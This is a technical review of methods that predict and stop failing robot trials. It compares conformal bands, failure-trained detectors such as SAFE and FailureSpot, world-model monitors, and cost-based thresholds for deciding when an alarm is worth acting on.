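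Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect with α set at 5% on four simulated tasks and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. At a balanced accuracy of 76%, a gate that stopped 5% of successes would catch 57% of failures. Picking the best score after seeing the results inflates these averages somewhat, although logpZO was among the top three scores in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

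Weighted accuracy, the paper's other accuracy measure, is a poor indicator of false rejection. It weights the share of failures caught by the share of trials that succeed, and the share of successes left alone by the share of trials that fail. On a simulated task of moving a can, the policy succeeded in 98% of trials, so a gate that stopped every trial would score 98%.

There is better evidence that a time-varying band gives earlier alarms. STAC, an older monitor, measures how much the policy's successive plans disagree and uses a constant threshold. On the nut task, its alarms came after 352 steps on average, although a typical success took 151. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a time-varying band, the average fell to 119 steps, and alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings. Some of this reduction could be due to extra false alarms, which weighted accuracy would mostly hide.

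The team also changed the conditions after calibration. In simulation, they moved a camera up by 10 cm partway through the trial, and the original bands still worked well. Changes had more effect on the real robot, where the team either crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. Most of the scores they tried then performed worse with the original bands, and in some cases the gate flagged almost every successful trial.

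Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That is reasonable for jerky motion near people. But if the robot would have folded the towel anyway, stopping it still prevents it from completing the task.

The practical remedy is to recalibrate the band with successes from the new conditions, which helped on the real robot. Recalibrating for the crumpled towel used 17 successes, 4 for the mean and 13 for the width. The policy succeeded in about 58% of crumpled-towel trials, so collecting 17 successes would take about 29 trials, with no reliable gate to stop the 12 or so that fail. With 13 trials for the width, the lowest false-rejection limit the band can guarantee is one in 14, or about 7%, above the 5% target.

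Recalibration works best when the new conditions raise all scores equally. In the brighter room, the new band would be 2.0 higher everywhere and would separate successes from failures as well as before. If successes varied more in the new room, the band would also have to be wider, and more failures would stay inside it.

### Requiring two warning signs

A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so another reply to the objection is to look for a second sign of trouble. FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, predicts failure only when the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain.

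FIPER measures how unfamiliar an observation is by comparing the outputs of two networks. One has random weights that never change, and FIPER trains the other to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful trials. The outputs match closely on familiar observations and tend to differ on new ones, so the size of the difference serves as the score.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action chunks from the policy for the same observation, 32 of them in a block-sorting task. It divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells and computes the entropy at each future step:

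entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of samples in a cell, and the score is the sum of the entropies over the chunk. Entropy distinguishes a choice between a few clear options from samples scattered across many. If half of the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with each half in a single cell, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two paths are. If 32 samples land in 32 different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. Variance would be high for the two clear paths if they were far apart.

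FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so one odd image is less likely to trigger an alarm. In FIPER's experiments, judging single steps with logpZO and a simple time-varying threshold set off an alarm in most successful trials.

The team compared a rule that requires both signs with one that requires either, using three kinds of threshold. The table gives averages over five tasks and values of α from 1% to 10%.

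| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both signs | Conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Both signs | Constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% |
| Both signs | Simple time-varying threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Either sign | Conformal band | 98% | 82% |
| Either sign | Constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% |
| Either sign | Simple time-varying threshold | 100% | 95% |

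The 91% figure comes from the preprint, and the conference version gives 92%. The false-rejection rate is 35% in both versions, far below the 95% from requiring only one of the two signs, but this still means rejecting about one success in three. The simple threshold has no guarantee, because it treats each time step separately. With the conformal band, requiring both signs cut the false-rejection rate to 16% but caught only 72% of failures.

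Stopping a trial only when both signs appear cannot stop more successes than using either sign alone. If each band stops at most a share α of successes, requiring both signs also stops at most α, while requiring either one could stop up to 2α. α averaged 5.5% in the tests, so the limits should have been about 5.5% and 11%. The measured rates with the band were 16% when both signs were required and 82% when either was enough.

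The main reason is probably that most test trials took place in altered conditions that the guarantee does not cover, such as blocks of a different size. The team also trained the unfamiliarity score on the same successes used for calibration. A network usually fits its training data better than new data, so this tends to set the limit too low. Finally, the two real-robot tasks had only 10 calibration trials each, too few to guarantee a false-rejection rate below 9%.

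So the experiment supports combining the two signs, but it also shows that the guarantee may mean little once conditions change. Results also differed between tasks. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, FIPER with the simple threshold stopped 56% of successes. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, against 69% for the team's own version of logpZO. Both figures are probably too high, because the team chose each method's window and threshold type by their results on these same tasks.

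### Predicting what should happen next

A world model predicts what a robot's cameras and sensors will record next. If it has learned only from successes, its predictions should become less certain when a trial starts to go wrong. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this uncertainty to monitor a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre.

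The experiment used 83 successful trajectories for training and validation, 14 more for calibration and testing, and nine failures for testing. In most of the failures, the robot dropped the cable. The team repeatedly split the 14 successes in half at random, setting the threshold on one half and testing on the other. On average, the monitor flagged 12% of successes and missed 5% of failures. Its nearest competitor, logpZO, flagged 13% and missed 9%, and used a network nearly 20 times as large.

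With seven calibration trials, the lowest false-rejection rate that can be guaranteed is one in eight, or 12.5%, so the measured 12% is about as expected. Both error rates are very uncertain. One trial changes the false-rejection rate by 14 percentage points, because the test set has only seven successes. A technician controlled the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, so the monitor still needs testing with an autonomous policy.

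In one failed trial, the uncertainty rose quickly while the grippers still held the cable, before it fell, which is the kind of early warning a gate needs. But the uncertainty also rose during attempts to grab the cable that were not failures. Even a normal action can look unfamiliar if it is rare, and Ward and colleagues attribute these rises to the small share of such attempts in the training data.

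Their other test used a simulated block-pushing task, where they forced failures by recolouring the block or changing its friction, so every failure involved something missing from the training data. The test does not show whether the monitor would accept a successful trial with a recoloured block, and the paper warns that harmless changes such as a new background colour could cause false alarms.

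### Adding a model of known failures

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) kept the model of success and added one trained on known failures. Their four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, photographs gauges in an office or at an industrial site. Known failures include a gauge that is out of view, partly hidden or seen from too wide an angle. The team left glare, shadow and blur out of the training data to test how the system handles unfamiliar conditions.

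Each model has its own threshold, and the two results together determine what the robot does:

| Fits the success model? | Fits the failure model? | Classification | Robot's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Success | Wait for the command to go to the next gauge |
| No | Yes | Known failure | Record the gauge and return to it later |
| No | No | Unfamiliar | Zoom in and check again, if the image is distant and blurry |

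The team trained and validated each model on 20 videos of about 10 seconds, and set the thresholds with 45 successes and 37 failures. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the most reliable score correctly classified 41 of 45 successes (an error rate of about 9%), 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 unfamiliar cases.

The second model is useful mainly because it lets the robot respond differently to different problems. If the system wrongly treats a success as unfamiliar, zooming in gives the robot another chance to read the gauge. In the live demonstration, though, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because of network delays.

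The second model did not improve the detection of unfamiliar cases. The success model alone flagged 50 of the 53, and requiring the failure model to reject them too reduced this to 48. Ho and colleagues do not compare the two designs on known failures, so their results do not show whether the second model helps detect more of them.

Having two models also makes the thresholds harder to set. Raising them from the 90th to the 95th percentile should let the success model accept more successes, but the number classified correctly fell from 41 of 45 to 34. The failure model probably began to accept some successes too, and the system has no class for a video that fits both models. When the team raised the thresholds to the highest calibration score, the system classified only 4 of the successes correctly.

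Ho and colleagues also question the premise that failures are too hard to collect, arguing that engineers can often gather them easily during training. This is plausible for gauges, where pointing the camera badly is enough to produce a failure, but much less so for collisions.

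## The case for training on failures and correcting for their rarity

A monitor trained only on successes can measure how unusual a scene is, but it has no examples of which unusual features cause failures. On the picking arm, a cup with a new pattern may change the image far more than a gripper that is one centimetre off centre, but only the off-centre gripper causes a failure. A monitor can learn this most directly from trials that failed because the gripper was off centre.

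The argument has become stronger as policies have become more general. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure predictor for vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to the paper, VLAs succeed on up to 80–90% of trials on familiar tasks, but only 30–60% on new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would therefore reject many trials that the policy could complete.

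The quadcopter experiment by Feldman and colleagues, described earlier, is a fairly direct test of whether failure data helps. At the same limit on missed failures, the detector that used both safe flights and crashes raised fewer false alarms than the one that used only safe flights. It also did better than a third detector that used only crashes, so the safe flights helped too.

Training on too few failures can also make a predictor too optimistic. Some gates, such as ContactGuard, score a prediction of what will happen next. If nearly all the training examples for the model making that prediction show cups rising with the gripper, it may predict a successful lift even when the fingers are about to miss the cup. The gate would then score a lift that won't happen. *World Models Dream of Success* reports that expanded training raised the AUROC for failure detection from 0.634 to 0.839 but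 had a mixed effect on task success.

### Weighting the two error rates

Having failures to train on doesn't solve the problem of their rarity. In 2022, Farid and colleagues proposed changing the quantity that training minimises. If p is the failure prevalence, M the missed-failure rate and F the false-rejection rate, then

total error = p × M + (1 − p) × F

On the picking arm, p is 5%, so F counts 19 times as much as M. Farid and colleagues replaced these shares with a weight λ that engineers choose:

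weighted error = (1 − λ) × M + λ × F

They call this a class-conditional objective because M and F are error rates computed separately for failures and successes. With λ = 0.95, it equals the picking arm's total error. With λ = 0.5, it equals one minus the balanced accuracy, so Gate A from the earlier comparison scores 15%, which is better than the 50% for a gate that accepts everything.

Engineers can derive λ from a judgment about harm. If one missed failure is as bad as w false rejections, then

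λ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + wp)

For w = 100, λ is about 0.16 on the picking arm. If a better policy reduced the failure rate to 1%, the same w would require a λ of about 0.50. Keeping λ fixed as the policy improves therefore changes how bad a missed failure is implicitly assumed to be.

Farid and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the weighted error in new environments. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the average error of networks drawn at random from a trained distribution. The limit is the error on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty shrinks with more data and grows as training moves the distribution away from its starting point. The limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over possible training sets, whereas a conformal guarantee limits only the average error over those sets.

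Rare failures make this guarantee expensive. The number of failures in a training set is partly a matter of luck, and allowing for this adds a term to the penalty:

(5/3) × √((1 − q) × ln(2/δ) / (Nq))

Here N is the number of trials, q is a cautious lower estimate of the share of the rarer outcome, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. Nq is roughly the number of failures. For the picking arm's 1,000 trials, with δ at 5%, this term alone is at least 0.44. The guarantee is then almost useless, because a gate that accepts everything has a weighted error of only 0.5 when λ is 0.5. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 3,900 failures, or 78,000 trials at the arm's failure rate. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that policies with a success rate such as 99.9% may need very many training samples.

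### The drone and mug experiments

Farid and colleagues tested their predictors on the mug-grasping arm and on a small drone that had to avoid obstacles. The drone's policy took a depth image as input and chose one of several prerecorded manoeuvres. It crashed on about 25% of simulated flights when the team placed obstacles at random, and on about 51% when they hid extra obstacles behind the first ones. The drone needs half a second to stop, so the predictor had to raise its alarm ten images before a collision.

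For the arm, the team saved the policy at three stages of training, with failure rates in simulation of about 12%, 22% and 47%. The table shows the results on the physical robots, including those for the 12% policy described earlier.

| Robot and setting | Failures caught | Successes stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone, random obstacles | 2 of 2 | 1 of 13 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 9 of 9 | 2 of 6 |
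| Arm, 12% failure policy | 4 of 4 | 2 of 26 |
| Arm, 22% failure policy | 6 of 7 | 3 of 23 |
| Arm, 47% failure policy | 11 of 12 | 3 of 18 |

(For the last policy, the paper prints 1 caught failure in 30 trials, but the four outcomes add up to 30 only if the number is 11.)

Across all 120 trials, the predictors caught 32 of 34 failures and stopped 11 of 86 successes, a false-rejection rate of 13%. On both robots, the false-rejection rate was higher in the settings with more failures. This is consistent with the one-step example when training minimises total error, but different results in one or two trials would change the pattern.

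To find out whether each alarm was correct, the team repeated the 14 of 30 drone trials that the predictor had stopped, this time without the predictor. This is a practical way to measure false rejection on a robot that stops after an alarm, but the second flight is never quite the same as the first, so a near miss could end in success or failure. On the arm, the team avoided this problem by running the predictor in shadow mode, letting each trial continue after an alarm. The team could let the arm fail because its failures were mostly failed grasps or a finger hitting the rim of a mug.

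The team tested the class-conditional objective in simulation by training drone predictors with different weights on missed failures and measuring both error rates in 20,000 new environments. The measured rates closely followed the theoretical limits. Engineers can therefore adjust the weight to get fewer missed failures or fewer false rejections, but doing so doesn't make the images any more informative. None of the drone flights tested this objective, because the team chose the predictors for those flights for their low limit on total error.

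### Setting the threshold from failures alone

Engineers can also correct the threshold instead of changing the training objective. Luo and colleagues set it using only the scores of recorded failures, so the number of successes doesn't affect the limit on missed failures. Engineers can then collect extra failures without adjusting any weights, as long as those failures resemble the ones the robot will have in use. When the team deleted safe examples from a driving dataset to make dangerous ones more common, the results hardly changed.

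The driving system predicted the paths of nearby vehicles and warned the driver if one was likely to come too close. With only 50 to 70 dangerous examples, it had a false-alarm rate well below 1% on this dataset. Grasping was harder, with 11% of good grasps stopped at a permitted miss rate of 5%, and 4% stopped at a permitted miss rate of 10%.

At these rates, the stricter threshold would stop about 105 of the picking arm's good trials to catch 47 or 48 failures, while the looser one would stop 38 to catch 45. Catching the last two or three failures would therefore mean stopping about 67 more good trials, which may still be worthwhile if those failures are collisions.

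The miss rate can vary a lot around its average from one calibration set to another. On a second driving dataset with a 4% target, its standard deviation over 100 random splits was 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target itself, although Luo and colleagues consider the corresponding variance of 0.0019 very low. Some of that variation is noise from testing on few dangerous examples, but an engineer with one calibration set should not expect a miss rate of exactly 4%.

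### Learning from the moment a person says stop

Feldman and colleagues also set the threshold from failures, but a person decides what counts as one. The person watches recorded flights and stops each one when it starts to look unsafe. The method then has four steps:

1. Save the state in which the person stopped each unsafe flight.
2. For each saved state, measure the distance to the nearest other saved state and subtract the distance to the nearest state from a safe flight.
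3. Sort the N results and take the k-th smallest as the threshold r, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the permitted miss rate.
4. During a new flight, compute the same difference for the current state, and raise an alarm if it is r or lower.

Suppose engineers use this method on the picking arm with four recorded failures and a permitted miss rate of 20%. The differences for the four failures are −3.0, −2.0, −1.5 and −0.5. Since k = 5 × 0.8 = 4, the threshold is the fourth smallest value, −0.5.

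| Current state | Distance to nearest failure | Distance to nearest success | Difference | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper off centre, as in a past failure | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | Correct alarm |
| Ordinary grasp | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Success kept |
| Ordinary grasp in a brighter room | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Success kept |
| New kind of failure | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Missed failure |

A detector that stopped anything more than 5.0 from the nearest success would stop both of the last two trials. A detector that uses recorded failures would avoid the false rejection in the brighter room but miss the new kind of failure. This trade-off is central to the disagreement over failure data. No threshold can separate the two trials, because their scores are identical.

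The permitted miss rate need not be very low if failures are rare. Feldman and colleagues point out that the chance of a failure without a warning is at most the miss rate times the failure prevalence. If 5% of the picking arm's trials fail and its engineers can accept one failure without a warning in 100 trials, they can allow a miss rate of 1% / 5% = 20%. This requires four recorded failures instead of the 19 needed for a 5% miss rate. The approach only makes sense if the failures are about equally bad, because a limit on all failures together could still allow the gate to miss every collision.

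In the quadcopter test, the team also compared their method with standard classifiers trained on the same flights. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did about as well as their method when they gave safe and unsafe states equal total weight. Without this balancing, it did worse, as did the neural networks and the other classifiers. So correcting for imbalance can matter at least as much as choosing a more powerful model.

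A second experiment used camera images from a simulated drone flying through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 of them. Each detector learned from 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, with the images first compressed to 400 numbers. Compressing them with principal component analysis, a simple method that keeps the directions in which the images vary most, led to fewer false alarms than using CLIP, a large pretrained image model, or a neural network trained on the safe flights. The paper suggests that larger models might do better with more data.

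The team also tested what happens when a kind of failure is missing from the training data. They trained detectors on crashes from flights that all started on one side of a room, then started a growing share of the test flights on the other side, where the drone hit different obstacles. The miss rate rose well above the 5% target. When a quarter of the training flights had started on the other side, the miss rate stayed close to 5%, whatever the mix of test flights.

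A few examples of each kind of failure may therefore be enough, but engineers need to know which kinds to look for. If a gate misses 5% of familiar failures and every failure of a new kind, and the new kind makes up 20% of all failures, the gate misses 24% of failures overall.

Failure data can also go out of date. In the original simulation, the controller crashed on 52% of flights. When the team barred it from the regions around recorded crashes, it still crashed on 32%, often at the corners of obstacles, where the earlier data had few examples. Leaving the controller unchanged until an alarm and then steering toward a recorded safe flight reduced crashes to 14%. A gate trained on an old policy's failures may miss the new policy's, so engineers should collect new failures after each major change.

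### Which part of a failed trial counts as failure

If a robot arm drops a cup at step 80 of a 100-step trial, the first 79 images may look exactly like those from a successful trial, and engineers must decide how to label them. Feldman and colleagues avoid the question by using only the state in which a person stopped the flight. SAFE labels every step of a failed trial as a failure.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) object in *FailureSpot* that this teaches the detector to treat normal behaviour as failure. They label a step as a failure only if the robot has stopped making meaningful progress, for example because it missed the object, got stuck or started moving at random.

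| Method | Steps labelled as failure in the dropped-cup trial | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feldman and colleagues | The step at which a person stops the trial | The labels depend on how cautious that person is |
| SAFE | Steps 1 to 100 | Normal steps carry the same label as the drop |
| FailureSpot | Steps 80 to 100 | Someone has to find the first bad step |

SAFE labels the early steps of a trial by its final outcome, which is correct if the score is meant to give the chance that the trial will eventually fail. With enough trials, a network trained with unweighted cross-entropy would give the first image a 5% chance of failure, then raise or lower that estimate as evidence appeared. The labels are wrong only if the score is meant to show whether something has already gone wrong.

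In practice, there are rarely enough failed trials. With 50 failures, a network can learn that a cup near the left edge means failure because the cup was there in several failed trials. SAFE weights failures and successes by inverse frequency, which pushes the scores of uninformative images towards 0.5. Both effects could cause false rejections early in a trial.

SAFE comes in two versions, which treat time differently. SAFE-LSTM uses a network with a memory of earlier steps and outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each step. SAFE-MLP looks at each step separately, gives it a value between 0 and 1, and adds the values up, so the score can only rise. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the values, the score at step t is

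s(t) = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_t

The training loss is the sum of s(t) over all steps in a successful trial, and the sum of t − s(t), each score's shortfall from its maximum, in a failed one. The first value is part of every score, so in a 100-step trial it counts 100 times in the loss, while the last value counts once. The loss therefore gives the most weight to the earliest images, which are the least likely to show a problem.

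Elapsed time can also reveal the outcome. In the LIBERO simulator, which both papers use, a trial ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed trials run until the time limit. A detector that only counted steps could separate them perfectly. SAFE prevents this in its main comparison by evaluating every trial of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

### Reducing the work of labelling each step

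Finding the first bad step in each of hundreds of trials takes a lot of work, so FailureSpot begins with rough automatic labels. It computes three quantities from the policy's planned movements: how much each plan disagrees with the one before it, the average size of all the planned movements, and the average size of those the robot carries out. It adds a smoothed version of each and combines them in a weighted sum rescaled to between 0 and 1. The detector first learns to predict this number from the policy's internal features.

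Ma and colleagues note that a failing robot may freeze or move violently, so both very small and very large movements are signs of trouble. The weighted sum behind these rough labels cannot treat both as signs of failure. It will tend to make a frozen arm look safe if larger movements raise the label, or a violently moving arm look safe if they lower it.

People then correct some of the labels. FailureSpot measures the detector's uncertainty at each step as the entropy over two outcomes, failure and no failure, which is highest when the predicted probability of failure is 0.5. FIPER also uses entropy, but over planned movements. A person labels each step of the trials with the highest average uncertainty, and the detector trains again on these labels. This concentrates human effort on difficult trials. But if the detector confidently mistakes a rare failure for normal behaviour, the trial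 will have low uncertainty and probably nobody will look at it. Engineers could reduce this risk by also labelling a random sample of failed trials.

Ma and colleagues report that their method detects failures better than existing methods, both for whole trials and for single steps, in tests with three policies on ten simulated tasks. The policies failed on about 19%, 39% and 46% of trials, so the tests do not show how well the method works when failures are rare.

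### How SAFE performs on new tasks

SAFE takes its input from the last layer of the VLA, just before the policy turns internal features into movements. SAFE found that in some simulated tests, the features from failed trials clustered together even across different tasks. A detector that learned to recognise this cluster might work on a task it had never seen.

SAFE-MLP had an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks across four combinations of policy and simulator. The best alternative, which measured how much closer the current features were to recorded failures than to recorded successes, scored 0.74. logpZO normally learns only from successes, but a version with a second model trained on failures scored 0.71. These comparisons show that SAFE uses failures somewhat better than the alternatives do, but they give little indication of how much the failures themselves help.

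STAC-Single, a faster version of the STAC monitor described earlier, is a more informative comparison because it needs no training on failures. On the three combinations where the team could use it, it averaged 0.74 on new tasks, against 0.80 for SAFE-MLP, though it was slightly better than SAFE-MLP on one of them. Learning from failures helped modestly on average, but not on every combination.

The methods performed much worse on a real robot. The team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, and no method had an AUROC above 0.64 on tasks left out of training. They suggest this was because the real tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common.

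SAFE's conformal band should keep the false-rejection rate within a set limit, but engineers have to calibrate it on familiar tasks, and scores may be higher on new ones. The rate exceeded that limit on three of the five benchmarks. Engineers who train on failures still need successful trials from the task the robot will perform.

The weakness can also show up as missed failures. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, SAFE-LSTM stopped few successful runs but missed most failures, even though SAFE's training gives extra weight to the rarer outcome.

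### Adding failures and successes from changed conditions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAFE more reliable by changing its data. They reran the policy with altered scenes or instructions, for example with distracting objects added or a command reworded, and put the resulting trials in the training set, the calibration set or both. Some of these trials succeeded, so the detector could learn that clutter or unusual wording does not always lead to failure.

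The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2C / (2C + R + M)

C is the number of failures caught, R the number of false rejections and M the number of missed failures. The table shows results on a real robot arm running two policies, averaged over nine threshold settings.

| Detector | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
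| --- | --- | --- |
| Always predicts failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST, added training trials only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST, added calibration trials only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST, both | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies, but with π0 every trained detector had a lower F1 score than a rule that always predicts failure. Used as a gate, that rule would stop every trial. It scores well because F1 does not count correctly predicted successes and because failures were common. Its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the trials failed. On the picking arm, with 5% failures, the same rule would have an F1 score of only about 0.10.

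The averages also include thresholds that few engineers would use. The nine thresholds correspond to permitted false-rejection rates from 10% to 90%, so good performance at 10% alone would raise a detector's average only slightly.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report that what they call ROC-AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.38 with π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 with π0-FAST. These figures are not comparable with SAFE's AUROC because the team calculated the area from the error rates at the nine thresholds. For the same reason, a value below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the detector is worse than chance. Ordinary AUROC does not depend on the threshold, but changing only the calibration data raised this figure from 0.26 to 0.34 with π0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from thresholds that cover a wider range of false-rejection rates, rather than from better ordering of trials.

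Simulation can make failures easier to collect. In one study, a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real trials performed better than one trained on the real robot when the simulated data included altered scenes and instructions. Engineers can simulate thousands of drops and collisions without damaging anything, but they would still need real trials to set the detector's threshold.

### Whether more failures reduce false rejections

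More recorded failures could reduce false rejections by improving the score or by allowing a less cautious threshold. The effect on the threshold is easier to calculate. With 25 recorded failures, the method that Feldman and colleagues use may exceed its target failure detection rate by up to 7.8 percentage points on average. With 100, the excess is at most 2.0 points.

Catching more failures than necessary can greatly increase false rejections. In the grasping experiment, catching 95% of failures instead of 90% nearly tripled the false-rejection rate. Adding calibration failures helps, but the benefit shrinks quickly, and going from 100 to 1,000 would remove less than two more points.

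The effect on the score is less certain. Results from Feldman and colleagues and *World Models Dream of Success* suggest that adding failures or expanding the training data can considerably improve detection. There is also some evidence of an effect on task success. In simulation, the verifier in *Guardian* raised it from 45% to 54%, while an untuned verifier harmed trials that were going normally. This gain is more persuasive than a higher AUROC because false rejections lower task success.

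However, *FailBench* (2026) reportedly finds that fine-tuned detectors do worse than general-purpose models. This may be because a detector tuned on a limited set of failures becomes good at recognising those and worse at recognising others, as happened when the quadcopter data left out one group of obstacles. A general-purpose model may recognise a wider range of dropped cups, even if its training data showed few robots dropping one.

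A direct test would train the same detector on 5, 25 and 100 failures, using the same successful trials each time. Researchers would then set each detector to miss the same share of failures and compare how many good trials each one stops. The experiments with SAFE and SAFECAST do not isolate the effect of the number of training failures, and the policies in them failed far more often than the picking arm does. At a 5% failure rate, collecting 100 training failures would take about 2,000 trials, and evaluation would require additional, unseen failures.

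## The case for judging a gate by what its stops cost

A gate that predicts failures accurately can still make a robot slower or more expensive to run. The gate helps only if what it saves by stopping failing trials, such as time or a cup that would have broken, outweighs what it loses by stopping good ones. Accuracy and AUROC don't measure these savings or losses. Critics of these measures argue that engineers should compare the time and money needed to complete a task with and without the gate.

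### When a stop is worth it

Suppose a trial has a probability p of failing. Let C_R be the cost of a false rejection, and C_M the loss that the robot avoids when the gate stops a real failure. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C_R and the expected saving is p × C_M. The saving is larger when

p > C_R / (C_R + C_M)

This is the earlier condition wp > 1 − p, with w = C_M / C_R. If C_M is a tenth of C_R, the gate should stop the robot only when the probability of failure is above about 91%.

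Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule and described the common mistake of measuring costs from different baselines. For example, the cost table for one well-known dataset of loan applicants assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, even though the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal.

The same mistake is easy to make with a robot. Suppose the picking arm is partway through a trial, and resetting the scene and completing the task from the start would take 60 seconds. If the trial were going to succeed, it would need 10 more seconds. If it were going to fail, it would run for another 30 seconds first, and the reset and retry would then take the same 60 seconds.

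| Time until the task is complete | Trial would have succeeded | Trial would have failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop now | 60 s | 60 s |
| Continue | 10 s | 90 s |

A false rejection wastes 60 − 10 = 50 seconds, and stopping a real failure saves 90 − 60 = 30 seconds, so the gate should stop a trial only when the chance of failure is above 50 / (50 + 30) = 62.5%. An engineer who used the full 60 and 90 seconds instead would set the threshold at 60 / (60 + 90) = 40%. The gate would then stop a trial with a 50% chance of failure, even though stopping takes 60 seconds and continuing takes 50 on average.

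The rule needs a real probability, so engineers who weight failures in training must first convert the scores to probabilities. Elkan recommends training on the data as collected and using the costs only to set the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same threshold, but warns that the threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate if the probabilities are inaccurate.

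Common accuracy metrics also build in assumptions about costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking models by accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally costly. For a model with accurate probabilities, AUROC averages over many cost ratios, weighted according to the model's own scores. Neither assumption reflects the actual cost of a reset or a dropped cup.

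### When the response does not help

C_M also depends on whether the response to an alarm can improve the outcome. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied this with software agents built on language models. A second model monitored each agent, and when it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or sent a warning. The second model's AUROC was 0.94, yet its interventions reduced one agent's success on a question-answering test by about 26 percentage points.

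Some interventions rescue a failing trial, and others disrupt one that would have succeeded. They raise the overall success rate only if

failure prevalence > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

In a pilot of 50 tasks in a simulated household, interventions rescued about 12% of failing trials and disrupted about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, intervening helps overall only if the agent fails on more than 82% of tasks. The agent failed on 89%, so the formula predicted a small gain, and the gain in the full test was up to 2.8 points. The pilot takes little effort to run, but only about five of its 50 tasks succeeded without help, so the estimated disruption rate was very rough.

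Two trials with the same risk can also need different responses. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, returned language agents to a saved point in a task and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Making the scores more accurate as probabilities did not help, because it left the cases in the same order. Training the same kind of model to predict the value of a handover instead of the risk of failure reduced the average loss due to bad decisions from 0.51 to 0.09 on the paper's utility scale.

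That comparison used an idealised expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with a real, stronger model as the expert, a controller trained on the results of handovers succeeded on 45% of tasks, compared with 37% for one that reacted to predicted failure. It also handed over less often. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

### Restoring a robot to the moment of the alarm

Nobody can return a physical robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state, but a simulator can. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used this to test monitors for two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Their data contains 1,562 ordinary trials, of which 262 failed. The main tests use LIBERO-Plus, a set of altered versions of tasks from the LIBERO simulator. The method has four steps:

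1. Run a trial normally, saving the full state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Restore a saved state and let the policy continue several times, with small random changes to the arm's movements.
3. Restore the same state and run a scripted recovery first. The arm freezes, in some cases lowers and releases what it is holding, and pulls back before the policy resumes.
4. Count how many of these branches succeed in the time that was left.

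The team ran 128,340 branches. They started with four from each state and used up to 16 where the result was close. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states without changes, and every replay reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly.

The team called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of its success rate was at least 50%. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 trials on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of these contained a state that was recoverable by continuing, while 33 contained one that was recoverable with the scripted recovery. But when the team weakened the policy by adding a lot of noise to its movements, the script did worse than continuing, with 41 of 87 failures recoverable instead of 51.

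Alarms often came too late for either option. When the response to an alarm was to continue, every real monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the failures where the team could compare the two times. But randomly timed alarms were also too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so late alarms alone do not show that a monitor is poor.

### The break-even false-rejection rate

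Interrupting a trial may not be worthwhile even when the trial is recoverable. For a gate that stops the robot and resets the scene, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the highest false-rejection rate at which the gate breaks even. They measure all losses in resets and weight time so that a successful trial of median length counts as 0.1 resets.

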